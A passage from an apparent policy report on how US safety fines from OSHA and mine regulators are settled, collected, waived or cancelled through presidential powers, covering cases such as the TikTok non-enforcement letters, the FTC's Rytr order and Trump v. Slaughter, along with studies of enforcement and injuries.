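Cuts to judges and their staff could delay more fines than the commission's empty seats do. More than 90 percent of mine cases ended in settlements in 2010, and a judge has to approve each one. The administration also closed the commission's Pittsburgh office and dismissed dozens of staff, including a judge, John Lewis. Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) quotes a mine operators' lawyer who had cases before Lewis and didn't know whom to call about them. Still, a backlog like the one in 2010 does not seem close, because the commission received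 about 2,400 new cases in 2025, roughly the number it handled comfortably in the early 2000s.

#### Whether empty seats are political override

A vacancy is a poor way to help one particular company because it delays every appeal, including those of employers with a good defense and those in which OSHA or MSHA is trying to restore a finding that a judge threw out. It still favors large employers, because one with a six-figure fine can afford to appeal and wait, while a small employer usually settles.

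It is also hard to blame one administration for these gaps. OSHRC's gap began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. The mine commission had an earlier gap that began in August 2018, when two terms expired while a nominee was waiting for a Senate vote, according to the National Law Review's *Mine Safety Commission Loses Quorum to Decide Cases* (2018). Neglect and routine Senate bargaining can explain most of the gaps. The mine commission's 2026 gap would have started in August even if Marvit had stayed, because he and the one other remaining member would have been one short of a quorum. His dismissal makes that gap harder to end, because the Senate now has to confirm two new members instead of one.

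The seats could stay empty for some time. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and will be able to block the president's nominees (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

Vacancies can destroy penalties as well as delay them, as happens at the Federal Election Commission, which Greenwood examines. The commission, which enforces campaign finance law, needs four members to approve enforcement actions. By December 2026, it had gone 19 months without a quorum and had more than 300 enforcement matters waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year time limit for seeking penalties. This risk is much greater for an agency whose members must vote to bring a case than for OSHRC and the mine commission, where vacancies don't let the time limit run out because the Labor Department has already brought the cases they hear.

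### Collecting the money

Once a mine fine is final and 30 days overdue, MSHA starts charging interest. It sends a demand letter after 45 days, adds 6 percent after 90 days, and must pass the debt to the Treasury before the debt is 120 days overdue. If the Treasury cannot collect, it returns the debt to MSHA, which may write it off if the operator has died, gone bankrupt or closed, or if two years have passed. MSHA reports uncollectable debts above $600 to the tax authorities as income of the mine's corporate owner.

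Most operators pay. From 2000 to 2017 MSHA collected about $900 million of the $1 billion it assessed, and 75 percent of operators paid in full, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. Collection therefore removes much less than OSHA's discounts or the settlements described earlier. (Whether operators who pay have fewer accidents is a separate question.)

An earlier audit was more critical of how MSHA tracked its debts. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Needs to Improve Its Civil Penalty Collection Practices* (2011) covered $147.1 million in fines that became final in fiscal years 2009 and 2010. MSHA had collected 85 percent of the money by October 2011, but it had no accurate view of how much operators still owed or how old the debts were. It referred debts to the Treasury inconsistently and did not always check that a debt was uncollectable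 before writing it off.

The auditors also followed up on a worse failure, in which MSHA forgot to set any fine for more than 5,000 violations between 1995 and 2006. By the time it reported the mistake in 2008, it was too late to fine the operators for 97 percent of the violations because the five-year limit had run out. MSHA mainly blamed poor monitoring by its managers.

#### What MSHA can do to an operator that won't pay

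MSHA can ask the Justice Department to sue an operator that hasn't paid, but the Justice Department decides whether to do so, and the two agencies used this option only six times from 2012 to 2017. MSHA can also issue a new citation for the failure to pay. If the operator still hasn't paid or agreed to a payment plan by the deadline, MSHA can close the mine by ordering all miners out until it does.

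MSHA closed mines this way only twice between 2012 and 2017. In 2018 its head, a Trump appointee, told staff to use the power more often. The agency issued closure orders to 15 operators that year and three in 2019. Eight of those 18 operators had no outstanding safety violations, so MSHA closed their mines only to collect unpaid fines.

Closing a mine cuts off its income, so the threat of closure is far stronger than interest or a demand letter, but its legal basis is less secure. The Mine Act neither expressly allows nor forbids closing a mine over an unpaid fine, and bills in 2015 and 2017 that would have allowed it failed. An operator could argue in court that Congress had considered the power and declined to grant it. MSHA also introduced the tougher approach without a public announcement or even an internal memo, so a later head of the agency could abandon it without one.

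Operators with unpaid fines can also open new mines. One operator owed $34,000 and had paid nothing since July 2015, but it opened a new mine in May 2017, three months after appearing on MSHA's list of the worst debtors. The auditors estimated that about 4,000 delinquent operators could have done the same. They recommended that MSHA check an operator's debts before issuing the identification number that every new mine needs. MSHA replied that it had no legal authority to refuse one. If an operator sells its mine, the debt normally stays with the seller, so MSHA can no longer close the mine over that debt.

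The best-known debtors were coal companies owned by the family of Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia and now a US senator. In May 2019 the Justice Department sued 23 of them for about $4.7 million in unpaid mine fines, interest and fees, some of it for violations dating back to 2014. The companies agreed in April 2020 to pay about $5 million. The federal government did not waive the fines even though Justice was a governor from the president's party. However, some of the mines had operated for years without paying.

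## Presidential powers to drop, release or cancel penalties

The Justice Department sued Jim Justice's coal companies over their unpaid fines, but it could have chosen not to. A president who wants to spare a company a federal penalty has five main legal tools. They differ in how much of the penalty they erase and in whether a later president can undo them.

| Power | Effect on the fine | Effect on the finding | Can a later president undo it? |
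|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to enforce | The agency never issues it | The agency never makes it | Yes, until the time limit for bringing a case runs out |
| Settle or dismiss a case | Falls or disappears | May disappear | Not if the dismissal is permanent |
| Reopen a final order | May disappear | May disappear | Probably only with a new case |
| Pardon or remit | Disappears, unless the company has already paid | Probably stays on record | No |
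| Remove officials | None directly | None directly | The new president can appoint others |

### Declining to enforce

The simplest way to spare a company a penalty is not to bring a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review such a refusal, because an agency must weigh its resources, priorities and chance of winning.

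Congress can overcome this presumption by passing a law that tells the agency when it must act. The justices in *Heckler* also left open whether courts could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

Declining to enforce doesn't make the violation legal, so a later administration can still bring a case if the time limit hasn't passed. With OSHA's six-month limit, a decision not to cite is nearly always permanent. A five-year limit is long enough for a new president to pursue some violations from the previous administration.

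#### The TikTok law

The largest recent example is a law that bars US app stores and cloud companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sells it. This law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, sets a penalty of $5,000 for each user. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, put the number of US users at 170 million, so a cloud company that kept the whole service running could owe up to $850 billion.

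The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and it took effect two days later. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, and Oracle and Akamai shut off its servers. The shutdown lasted about 12 hours. According to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, Oracle and Akamai restored the service that evening, apparently because Trump's campaign had informally assured them that he would protect them.

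Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. In April he extended the delay to June 19. The law allowed a 90-day extension, but only if he certified to Congress that a legally binding sale was under way. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, pointed out that no such sale was in progress.

Attorney General Pamela Bondi then put the promise in writing. In letters collected as the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she told companies that they had committed no violation and owed nothing. The legal website Lawfare listed ten companies that received letters from the department. On April 5, Bondi also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them. Her same-day letters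 to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft did not include that promise.

Bondi gave two legal grounds. She read the law as not applying where it would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign policy, and Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown would do so. She also claimed that her control over federal litigation let her make settlements that limit what later officials can do.

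#### Whether the letters bind a later president

Before the letters, Rozenshtein had already examined entrapment by estoppel, the defense that the companies would probably use. It protects people who broke the law because they reasonably believed officials who told them that their conduct was legal. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court used this reasoning to protect demonstrators whom the police had allowed to protest in a prohibited place. But courts have rarely protected people who relied on a mere promise not to prosecute, because that would let a president suspend any law by making such promises.

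Bondi's letters seem designed to fit the exception. They declare the conduct legal, and they come from the only official with authority to enforce the law. Her position is therefore stronger than the one Rozenshtein criticized in January, when the companies had only an executive order that expressly created no enforceable rights. But Apple and Google would have to show that they reasonably believed the conduct was legal. Both had removed the app as soon as the law took effect, which suggests that their lawyers thought the law applied to them.

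The settlement argument is weaker. Bondi's letters to Apple and Google mention no lawsuit, payment or promise from the companies, so it is hard to see what was settled. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that the letters would probably not bind a later administration. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* reported that serious defenses of their lawfulness were hard to find. The disagreement is therefore mostly between the Justice Department and outside lawyers, who have the better case.

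The letters may still protect the companies in practice. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, and the five-year limit on the earliest violations will run out just under a year later. That administration would have to move quickly and want to impose ruinous fines on companies that had relied on a president's word. Congress could also grant the companies immunity, as it did for telephone companies in 2008. Lawfare considered it very unlikely that a rival company or a group of users could force the government to enforce the law.

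The companies' behavior shows how much a promise can weaken a penalty. Even a 1 percent chance of owing $850 billion is an expected cost of $8.5 billion. Oracle and Akamai must have either thought the risk was far smaller than that or worried more about refusing the incoming president.

### Settling or dismissing a case

Once the government has brought a case, its lawyers can settle or drop it. Early in an ordinary federal lawsuit, they can dismiss the case on their own. Later, they can do so with the defendant's signature, which a company would readily give to avoid a fine. A judge has a real say mainly when the two sides want a court order to put their settlement into effect.

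OSHA and mine cases follow the separate rules described earlier. One of these rules requires OSHA to get approval from the Justice Department or Treasury before waiving a large debt. That restrains OSHA but not the president, who appoints the heads of both departments.

A dismissal "with prejudice" ends the claim permanently, while one without prejudice lets the government sue again if the deadline for suing has not passed. A dismissal with prejudice would protect Apple better than Bondi's letter, but the Justice Department would have had to sue Apple first.

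### Reopening a final order

An uncontested OSHA citation becomes a final order, which settles the matter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has much more freedom to revise its final orders. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets it alter or cancel one if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it.

#### The Rytr order

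In December 2025 the FTC used the public-interest ground to cancel a consent order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews, among other things. The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that customers could use the tool to deceive people with false reviews, and that some had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. Rytr settled by accepting a ban on offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The commission's Democratic majority approved the order on December 16, 2024, about a month before Trump took office. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

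Trump made Ferguson FTC chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cited this instruction and then argued that the original complaint had never described a violation.

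One of the complaint's two legal theories was that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive the public. The commissioners replied that this theory applies when a company supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, and it acknowledged that the tool could produce an editable first draft. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

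The other theory was that the service was unfair to consumers. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The commissioners found that the complaint had not shown such an injury and that there was no evidence for its claim that the service had almost no legitimate use.

These are serious weaknesses, especially the lack of any published fake review. But a customer who generates thousands of reviews is unlikely to be writing about personal experience, and the FTC might have used such records to argue that Rytr should have known. The commissioners also went further than their reasoning allowed when they declared that Rytr had not broken the law, because a badly argued complaint leaves open whether the company did anything wrong.

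The FTC would normally send the company its proposed changes to the order and allow 30 days for an answer, but Rytr consented and waived that step. Because the company and the agency wanted the same result and did not need a judge's approval, nobody had to defend the old order.

The cancellation only partly fits the definition of political override used here. Ferguson had raised his legal objections in September 2024, ten months before the AI Action Plan, so the White House did not invent them. But the White House used the plan to tell the FTC to look for orders that burdened AI, and a company in another industry with an equally weak case against it would not have benefited from that review. Nothing in the order suggests that Rytr asked for special treatment. The FTC also said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive customers about their AI, citing its 2025 order against DoNotPay.

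The order mentions no fine, so S does not apply. The ban still lasted only about a year. The FTC needs no stronger reason to cancel an order than it needed to issue one. If an AI safety law contained a similar public-interest clause, each new majority could reconsider the previous majority's orders.

### Pardoning a company or remitting its fine

The president's constitutional power to pardon "Offences against the United States" covers criminal fines, such as the $500,000 in the Crandall Canyon case, but its effect on civil penalties is less settled. The main precedent, *The Laura* (1885), concerns a safety rule. A man had sued over a steamboat that carried too many passengers, and the Treasury Secretary used a federal statute to forgive the penalties. The Supreme Court upheld the statute and remarked that the president could also remit fines and penalties of every kind under federal law.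 That remark supports a broad power, but the Court did not need it to decide the case.

Congress could not easily stop a president from using pardons to cancel penalties. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts listed pardons among the presidential powers outside Congress's control.

The pardon power covers only federal offenses, so a president cannot forgive a fine under state law. Under *Knote v. United States* (1877), a pardon also can't recover a fine once the company has paid it to the Treasury. A company that delays payment through years of appeals can therefore still have its fine pardoned.

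A pardon removes the punishment but does not mean the agency was wrong, so the finding should stay on the public record. It is unclear whether the agency could still use the finding to raise the company's next fine.

### Removing officials and *Trump v. Slaughter*

A president can also replace the people who decide on penalties. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he did not accuse them of any of these. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

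On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the protection by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, that other officials only exercise it on his behalf, and that he can be responsible for them only if he can fire them. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789 and that the Court confirmed it in 1926 in a case about a fired postmaster.

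The 1935 decision avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than truly executive. Roberts answered that the modern FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and that all of these are executive tasks. As evidence of the agency's power, he cited a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon from 2025. An agency's power to impose large fines is therefore part of the reason the president must control it.

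Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by two other justices. She argued that the Constitution has no clause on removing such officials, that early writers disagreed about their removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Roberts also argued that making an agency independent of the president leaves it subject to politics, makes it more responsive to Congress, and makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame. His point about Congress is fair, since legislators also pressure agencies. But voters can blame a president for a dropped fine only if they learn that he intervened. The public learned of the disputed contacts in Nevada and Indiana from a leaked file and a secret recording.

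The firings may also have affected the Rytr case. Slaughter and Bedoya were in the majority that approved the order in 2024, and only Ferguson and another Republican, Mark Meador, remained when it was cancelled. If both Democrats had stayed and voted to keep the order, the vote would have been tied unless Trump had filled the fifth seat.

#### Bodies that only judge cases

The ruling is less clear about the two safety review commissions, which neither write rules nor prosecute. Their best precedent is *Wiener v. United States* (1958), in which the Court protected a member of the War Claims Commission, which decided compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. Roberts described that commission as "solely adjudicatory" and did not expressly overrule *Wiener*. He also left open the status of specialist courts such as the Tax Court, and of any agency that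 exercises no executive power. Six months earlier, the D.C. Circuit (2025) had suggested that *Humphrey's Executor* most plausibly still applied to purely adjudicatory bodies.

Even so, the D.C. Circuit upheld the firing of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mainly hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court declined to review the case the day after *Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The refusal set no precedent, but it left the firing in place.

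Ogletree Deakins had already warned in December 2025 that OSHRC's commissioners could lose their protection from being fired at will for similar reasons. OSHRC can confirm or change civil penalties, and its decisions are final within the executive branch. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Setting a company's fine seems to fit that description better than paying compensation to former prisoners does. So courts will probably let presidents fire the review commissioners at will, although the question is still open.

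Moshe Marvit's case could have settled whether a president can remove members of the mine commission. A presidential aide emailed him on May 1, 2026, to say that his appointment was over, more than two years before his term was due to end. He sued six days later. According to his lawsuit, no president had ever tried to remove a sitting member of the commission (Northey, 2026, *Mine safety official sues Trump for 'unlawful' firing*). The government asked the judge to dismiss the case a month after *Slaughter*, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Marvit v. Trump*. Marvit dropped the case on September 2, two days before his response was due.

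A commissioner who refuses to approve a settlement now has to consider that the president might fire her for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may also have implications for the administrative law judges who hear safety cases first, so they could eventually face the same risk. But firing a commissioner does not undo her past decisions, and the Senate has to confirm her replacement.

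#### The Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038, accusing her of having committed mortgage fraud before she took office. The Court ruled five to four that she could stay because he had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) adds that the justices upheld the rule that a president needs cause to remove a governor.

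The Court bases the Federal Reserve's exception on history. It sees the Fed as part of a tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades without being under the president's full control. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. A new AI regulator would have no comparable predecessor to support an exemption.

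#### A federal AI safety commission

Suppose Congress created a commission that could write AI safety rules, investigate companies and fine them. It would closely resemble the FTC, so the president could fire its members at will even if the law said otherwise. In earlier cases the Supreme Court removed the invalid protection against firing and left the rest of the law in force. If it did the same here, the commission would keep all its power to fine companies, but the president could fire members for using that power.

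Congress could still limit the president's influence in some ways. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, procedural rules, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a requirement for more than a simple majority. If the FTC had needed three votes to cancel a final order, Ferguson and Meador could not have cancelled Rytr's by themselves. But requiring three votes for every decision would make it harder to issue a fine, and a president could block new fines by leaving seats empty. Congress would do better to require three votes only for cancellations.

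A commission that only investigated AI accidents and reported to Congress would have a better claim to independence. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and he distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to sue. The commission's members could not fine anyone, but they could publish findings with less fear of dismissal.

*Slaughter* interprets the president's powers under the federal Constitution. Whether a governor can fire the officials who enforce a state's AI law depends on that state's constitution and statutes.

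## What statistics show about politics, fines and injuries

Studies using records of many thousands of inspections suggest that politics affects how strictly OSHA enforces the law and that stricter enforcement prevents injuries. But the studies of politics mostly measure general strictness, not favors for particular companies.

### Whether politics changes enforcement

Scholz and Wei (1986), in *Regulatory Enforcement in a Federalist System*, compared OSHA enforcement in all 50 states from 1976 to 1983. They used regression to estimate how enforcement varied with one factor while holding others constant. Enforcement responded most consistently to officials' daily contacts with interest groups. It also varied with accident and unemployment rates. The party and ideology of elected officials led to actions that Scholz and Wei called more "symbolic". State plans were more responsive than federal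 OSHA to both politics and local conditions. The study used annual totals for each state, so it can't show whether a particular company was treated leniently, and it did not cover bargaining over fines.

Politics within a single state seemed to matter too. Scholz, Twombly and Headrick (1991), in *Street-Level Political Controls Over Federal Bureaucracy*, studied New York's counties from 1976 to 1985 and found more active enforcement in areas with liberal, Democratic legislators. County parties had the most influence over decisions that OSHA left to its local offices, while members of Congress had more influence over decisions that headquarters could easily control. However, unions may partly explain the difference in enforcement, because they may be stronger in areas that elect liberal Democrats and could bring in more inspectors by filing complaints.

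*The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) followed seven federal agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven changed their behavior in response to political pressure. Appointments had the largest effect, ahead of budgets, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganizations. If that still holds, the president's power to fire commissioners, which *Trump v. Slaughter* confirmed, could affect enforcement a great deal, because it lets a president replace them sooner. But the study covers only one change of president, and many other things changed at the same time.

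Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, criticized the earlier research for adding up the influence of the president and Congress as if they acted separately, when each can block the other. In Kim's analysis, OSHA's overall level of enforcement mainly followed shifts in what elected politicians collectively wanted, and its independence depended on how much those politicians disagreed.

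Political pressure doesn't always produce favoritism. In a book on OSHA, Huber (2009) examined whether an agency's leaders can respond to it with "strategically neutral" enforcement. Treating similar companies alike makes an agency harder to accuse of bias, so political scrutiny may lead its leaders to enforce the rules more consistently.

#### Fines under Republican and Democratic presidents

The study closest to the subject of reduced fines is by Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*. They analyzed 1.6 million inspections by federal OSHA and state plans between 1990 and 2010. The median initial fine was $1,625 in 1997 dollars, and companies later got an average of 26 percent off. Jung and Makowsky estimated these differences under Republican presidents, compared with Democratic ones:

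| Outcome | Federal inspections | State inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an inspector finds a violation | 6 points higher | 2 points higher |
| Chance that a violation leads to a fine | 7.1 points lower | 9.3 points lower |
| Size of the initial fine | 55% smaller | 68% smaller |

Companies afterwards negotiated smaller reductions, on average, under Republican presidents. S, the share of the proposed penalty that survives, could therefore rise while companies paid less. Suppose OSHA proposes $1,000 under one president and settles for $740, then proposes $450 for the same violation under the next president and settles for $360. S rises from 0.74 to 0.80, but the company pays less than half as much.

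The pattern reversed among the largest percentage reductions, which were up to 10 percentage points larger under Republican presidents. State agencies' largest reductions were also up to four points larger where the local member of Congress was a Republican. Jung and Makowsky suggest that lobbying is worth the effort only when a company can win a large reduction. But they measured reductions as percentages, so a 90 percent cut to a $1,000 fine counts as one of the largest. The result doesn't show that lobbying helped the companies with the most money at stake.

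The estimates of 55 and 68 percent are probably unreliable. The presidency changed parties only three times in these 21 years, so anything else that changed at about the same time could look like an effect of party. The model also includes a separate effect for each year, which is very hard to distinguish from the effect of party because a president's party hardly ever changes within a year. Jung and Makowsky saw no obvious difference between administrations in the yearly totals of inspections and initial fines. Oddly, the estimated effect was also larger for state agencies, which the president does not run.

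Their results for unemployment are easier to believe, because unemployment varies between states in the same year. When it rose by one percentage point, the chance that an inspector found a violation fell by 1.6 points, and the drop came entirely from state agencies. OSHA officials had told Scholz and Wei decades earlier that they worried about adding to unemployment in bad times. An agency can therefore become more lenient without a politician asking it to.

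The president's party is also a poor guide to how strict enforcement will be in a particular year. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's *Report Detailing OSHA Enforcement Actions from 1972 Through 1998* shows that serious, willful and repeat violations fell by 51 percent from 1994 to 1995, under President Clinton, a Democrat, and total penalties fell by 47 percent, to $61 million. Republicans had just won control of Congress, which may have mattered more than the president's party. OSHA also downgraded or dismissed a larger share of serious, willful and repeat violations under Clinton than under any earlier president.

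Some evidence suggests that companies' own political activity affects enforcement. Among large corporations between 1981 and 2006, higher political spending was more strongly associated with fewer OSHA violations when Republicans held Congress or the presidency. Inspections did not show this pattern, so the difference may have arisen after inspectors reached the workplace. But companies that spend heavily on politics may differ from others in many ways, including how much they spend on safety.

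None of this shows how common political override is. A president who openly promises lighter enforcement and appoints officials to deliver it would lower average fines without anyone doing a favor for a particular company.

### Whether weaker enforcement costs safety

It is hard to measure whether inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so an inspection can appear to work even if it did nothing. An inspection can also appear to make a workplace more dangerous, because inspectors often make companies keep better records of injuries.

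#### Random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's state plan, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which provided a way around the first problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA could have inspected but didn't. It counted workers' compensation claims instead of injuries in company logs, because an inspection doesn't change the incentive to record a claim.

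Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Because the sample was small, the true effects could have been as low as about 2 percent and 8 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put companies out of business. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

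Only the inspected group was chosen at random. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the original draw, so they built the comparison group by matching industry, region and size. For this reason, reviewers at the U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence as "moderate", though they were satisfied that the two groups followed similar trends before the inspections.

A later study of federal OSHA makes the result more convincing. OSHA had randomly assigned some inspections under a program for workplaces with very high injury rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

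We can't tell from either result how much of the improvement came from fines. An inspector also points out hazards, orders repairs and makes managers think about safety. Levine reported that workers' compensation costs in the California sample averaged $25,253 per employer a year, so a 26 percent reduction was worth about $6,566, four times the median initial fine in Jung and Makowsky's national data. If fines in the California sample were similar, they were probably not employers' main reason to improve, since reducing injuries would save them more.

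According to Jung and Makowsky, a 1993 study by Wayne Gray and John Scholz found that workplaces had fewer accidents in the years after OSHA penalized them. But OSHA didn't choose those workplaces at random, and Levine notes that several older studies found no link between inspections and injuries.

#### Press releases about violations

Fines may influence other companies more than the company that pays, an effect known as general deterrence. Johnson (2020) studied this in *Regulation by Shaming*, using a policy that OSHA began in 2009. OSHA was to send a press release to local media and trade publications whenever violations led to a fine of at least $40,000 (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*).

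A company fined $41,000, just above the threshold, has probably committed similar violations to one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If nearby workplaces improve more after the $41,000 fine, publicity is the likely reason.

After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other companies within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association. Injuries also fell. By comparison, earlier research found that an ordinary inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release.

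The effect seems to depend on workers, since companies improved only where they faced a threat of union action. Johnson's evidence suggests that they wanted to avoid costly reactions from their employees. The same publicity might have much less effect in an industry without unions.

Johnson's comparison measures the effect of publicizing a violation in a press release, on top of a fine of around $40,000. It doesn't show whether the fine itself deterred anyone, or whether the press release would have worked as well if OSHA had later withdrawn the citation.

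#### The dispute over mine fines

The evidence on mines appears to conflict. In 2014 NPR investigated thousands of mines and found that those that persistently failed to pay their fines had injury rates 50 percent higher than those that paid. The unpaid fines totaled nearly $70 million. NPR's *Mines No Safer Despite $1 Billion In Fines, Federal Audit Says* describes Kentucky Darby, where an explosion killed five miners in 2006. Its operators built up nearly $3 million in fines afterwards, and its owners failed to pay $500,000 in fines for safety failures that contributed to the explosion.

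NPR's findings prompted the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's 2019 audit of 18 years of mine fines. The auditors found "no correlation between penalties paid and the safety of mine operations", although they had expected operators with poor payment records to have a higher number of severe accidents (those that caused death or permanent injury). Operators that had paid less than half of their fines had about as many severe accidents on average as those that had paid everything. The 20 operators with the most severe accidents had paid an average of 98 percent of their fines.

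The auditors counted accidents without adjusting for how many hours miners had worked, and they grouped mines by operator. NPR used injury rates at individual mines. An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right:

| Mines | Hours worked | Injuries | Injuries per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large operator: nine mines that pay | 4,500,000 | 90 | 4.0 |
| Large operator: one mine that doesn't | 500,000 | 15 | 6.0 |
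| Small operator that pays | 100,000 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Small operator that doesn't | 100,000 | 3 | 6.0 |

(200,000 hours is about a year's work for 100 people.)

NPR's method gives the mines that don't pay their fines an injury rate 50 percent higher than those that do. The auditors' method counts 105 injuries for the large operator, which has paid most of its fines, and three for the small operator, which never pays. Even if the auditors had calculated a rate for each operator, the large operator's would have been 4.2, because it would have combined the bad mine with nine better ones.

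The auditors' most surprising result probably has a similar explanation. Operators that had paid more than 99 percent but less than 100 percent of their fines had the highest average number of severe accidents. If all fines were the same size, an operator with one unpaid fine would need more than 100 fines to be in this group. Yet 84 percent of fined operators had 100 or fewer violations over the 18 years. The group must therefore consist largely of big operators with many violations, and big operators have more accidents because they employ more miners.

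NPR also counted injuries only while a mine was behind on its payments, and the auditors did not say whether they had done the same. The auditors combined coal mines with other mines. Wes Addington, a lawyer who had done his own analysis of unpaid fines, objected that coal mining is far more dangerous and that mixing the two distorts the results. The auditors told NPR that they had studied operators because operators are responsible for both safety and payment, but did not answer its specific questions.

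The audit's figures on repeat violations are harder to dismiss, and they show little difference between operators that paid their fines and those that didn't. Among 15,954 operators with severe violations, 73 percent of those that paid had repeated severe violations, compared with 77 percent of those that didn't. For repeated severe violations in at least five years, the shares were 38 and 37 percent. But the auditors did not adjust these figures for the number of inspections or hours worked. A large operator gets more inspections, so even if it pays its fines, it has more chances to be cited again.

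NPR's method is better for comparing how dangerous the mines were, but its result doesn't prove that making operators pay would prevent injuries. Running out of money may cause a mine to stop both paying its fines and maintaining its equipment.

The audit doesn't prove that fines are useless, either, because the auditors compared only operators that had been fined, including those that hadn't paid. MSHA officials said they couldn't separate the effect of fines from that of their other safety work, but they agreed to look for ways to measure it.

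#### The effect of waiving a fine

No study described here isolates the effect of waiving a fine that an agency has already issued. The research on random inspections measured the effect of being inspected, and the research on press releases measured the effect of publicizing violations. Unpaid mine fines differ from waived ones because MSHA can still try to collect them. Jung and Makowsky studied reductions in fines, but not what happened to safety afterwards.

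The inspection studies suggest a rough limit on how much waiving a fine could reduce safety in ordinary cases. If an inspection and everything that follows it, including the fine, reduces injuries by about 9 percent, then waiving the fine should not lose more than that reduction at the same workplace. The loss would probably be smaller, because the employer may still make the repairs. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported that mine operators eventually fixed 99 percent of their violations, even though a quarter of operators did not pay their fines in full.

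This limit may not apply to a fine of several hundred thousand dollars, which could matter much more to a company than the typical OSHA fine. It also doesn't account for effects on other companies. Johnson's results suggest that news about one employer can change the behavior of many others, so a well-known waiver might do most of its damage at companies that didn't receive it.

A better study would compare similar companies whose fines shrank by different amounts for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, if the mine commission assigned settlements to judges roughly at random, researchers could compare later injury rates at mines whose cases went to strict and lenient judges. Political overrides would be much harder to study this way, because the companies that get them are likely to be larger and better connected than the rest.

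## AI safety penalties in the United States and who can drop them

American AI safety laws are too new for statistics like these, but their texts show who controls each fine. California and New York each let only one elected official sue over a serious violation, and that official can choose not to. A bill in Congress would let more officials sue, but it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on the same subjects.

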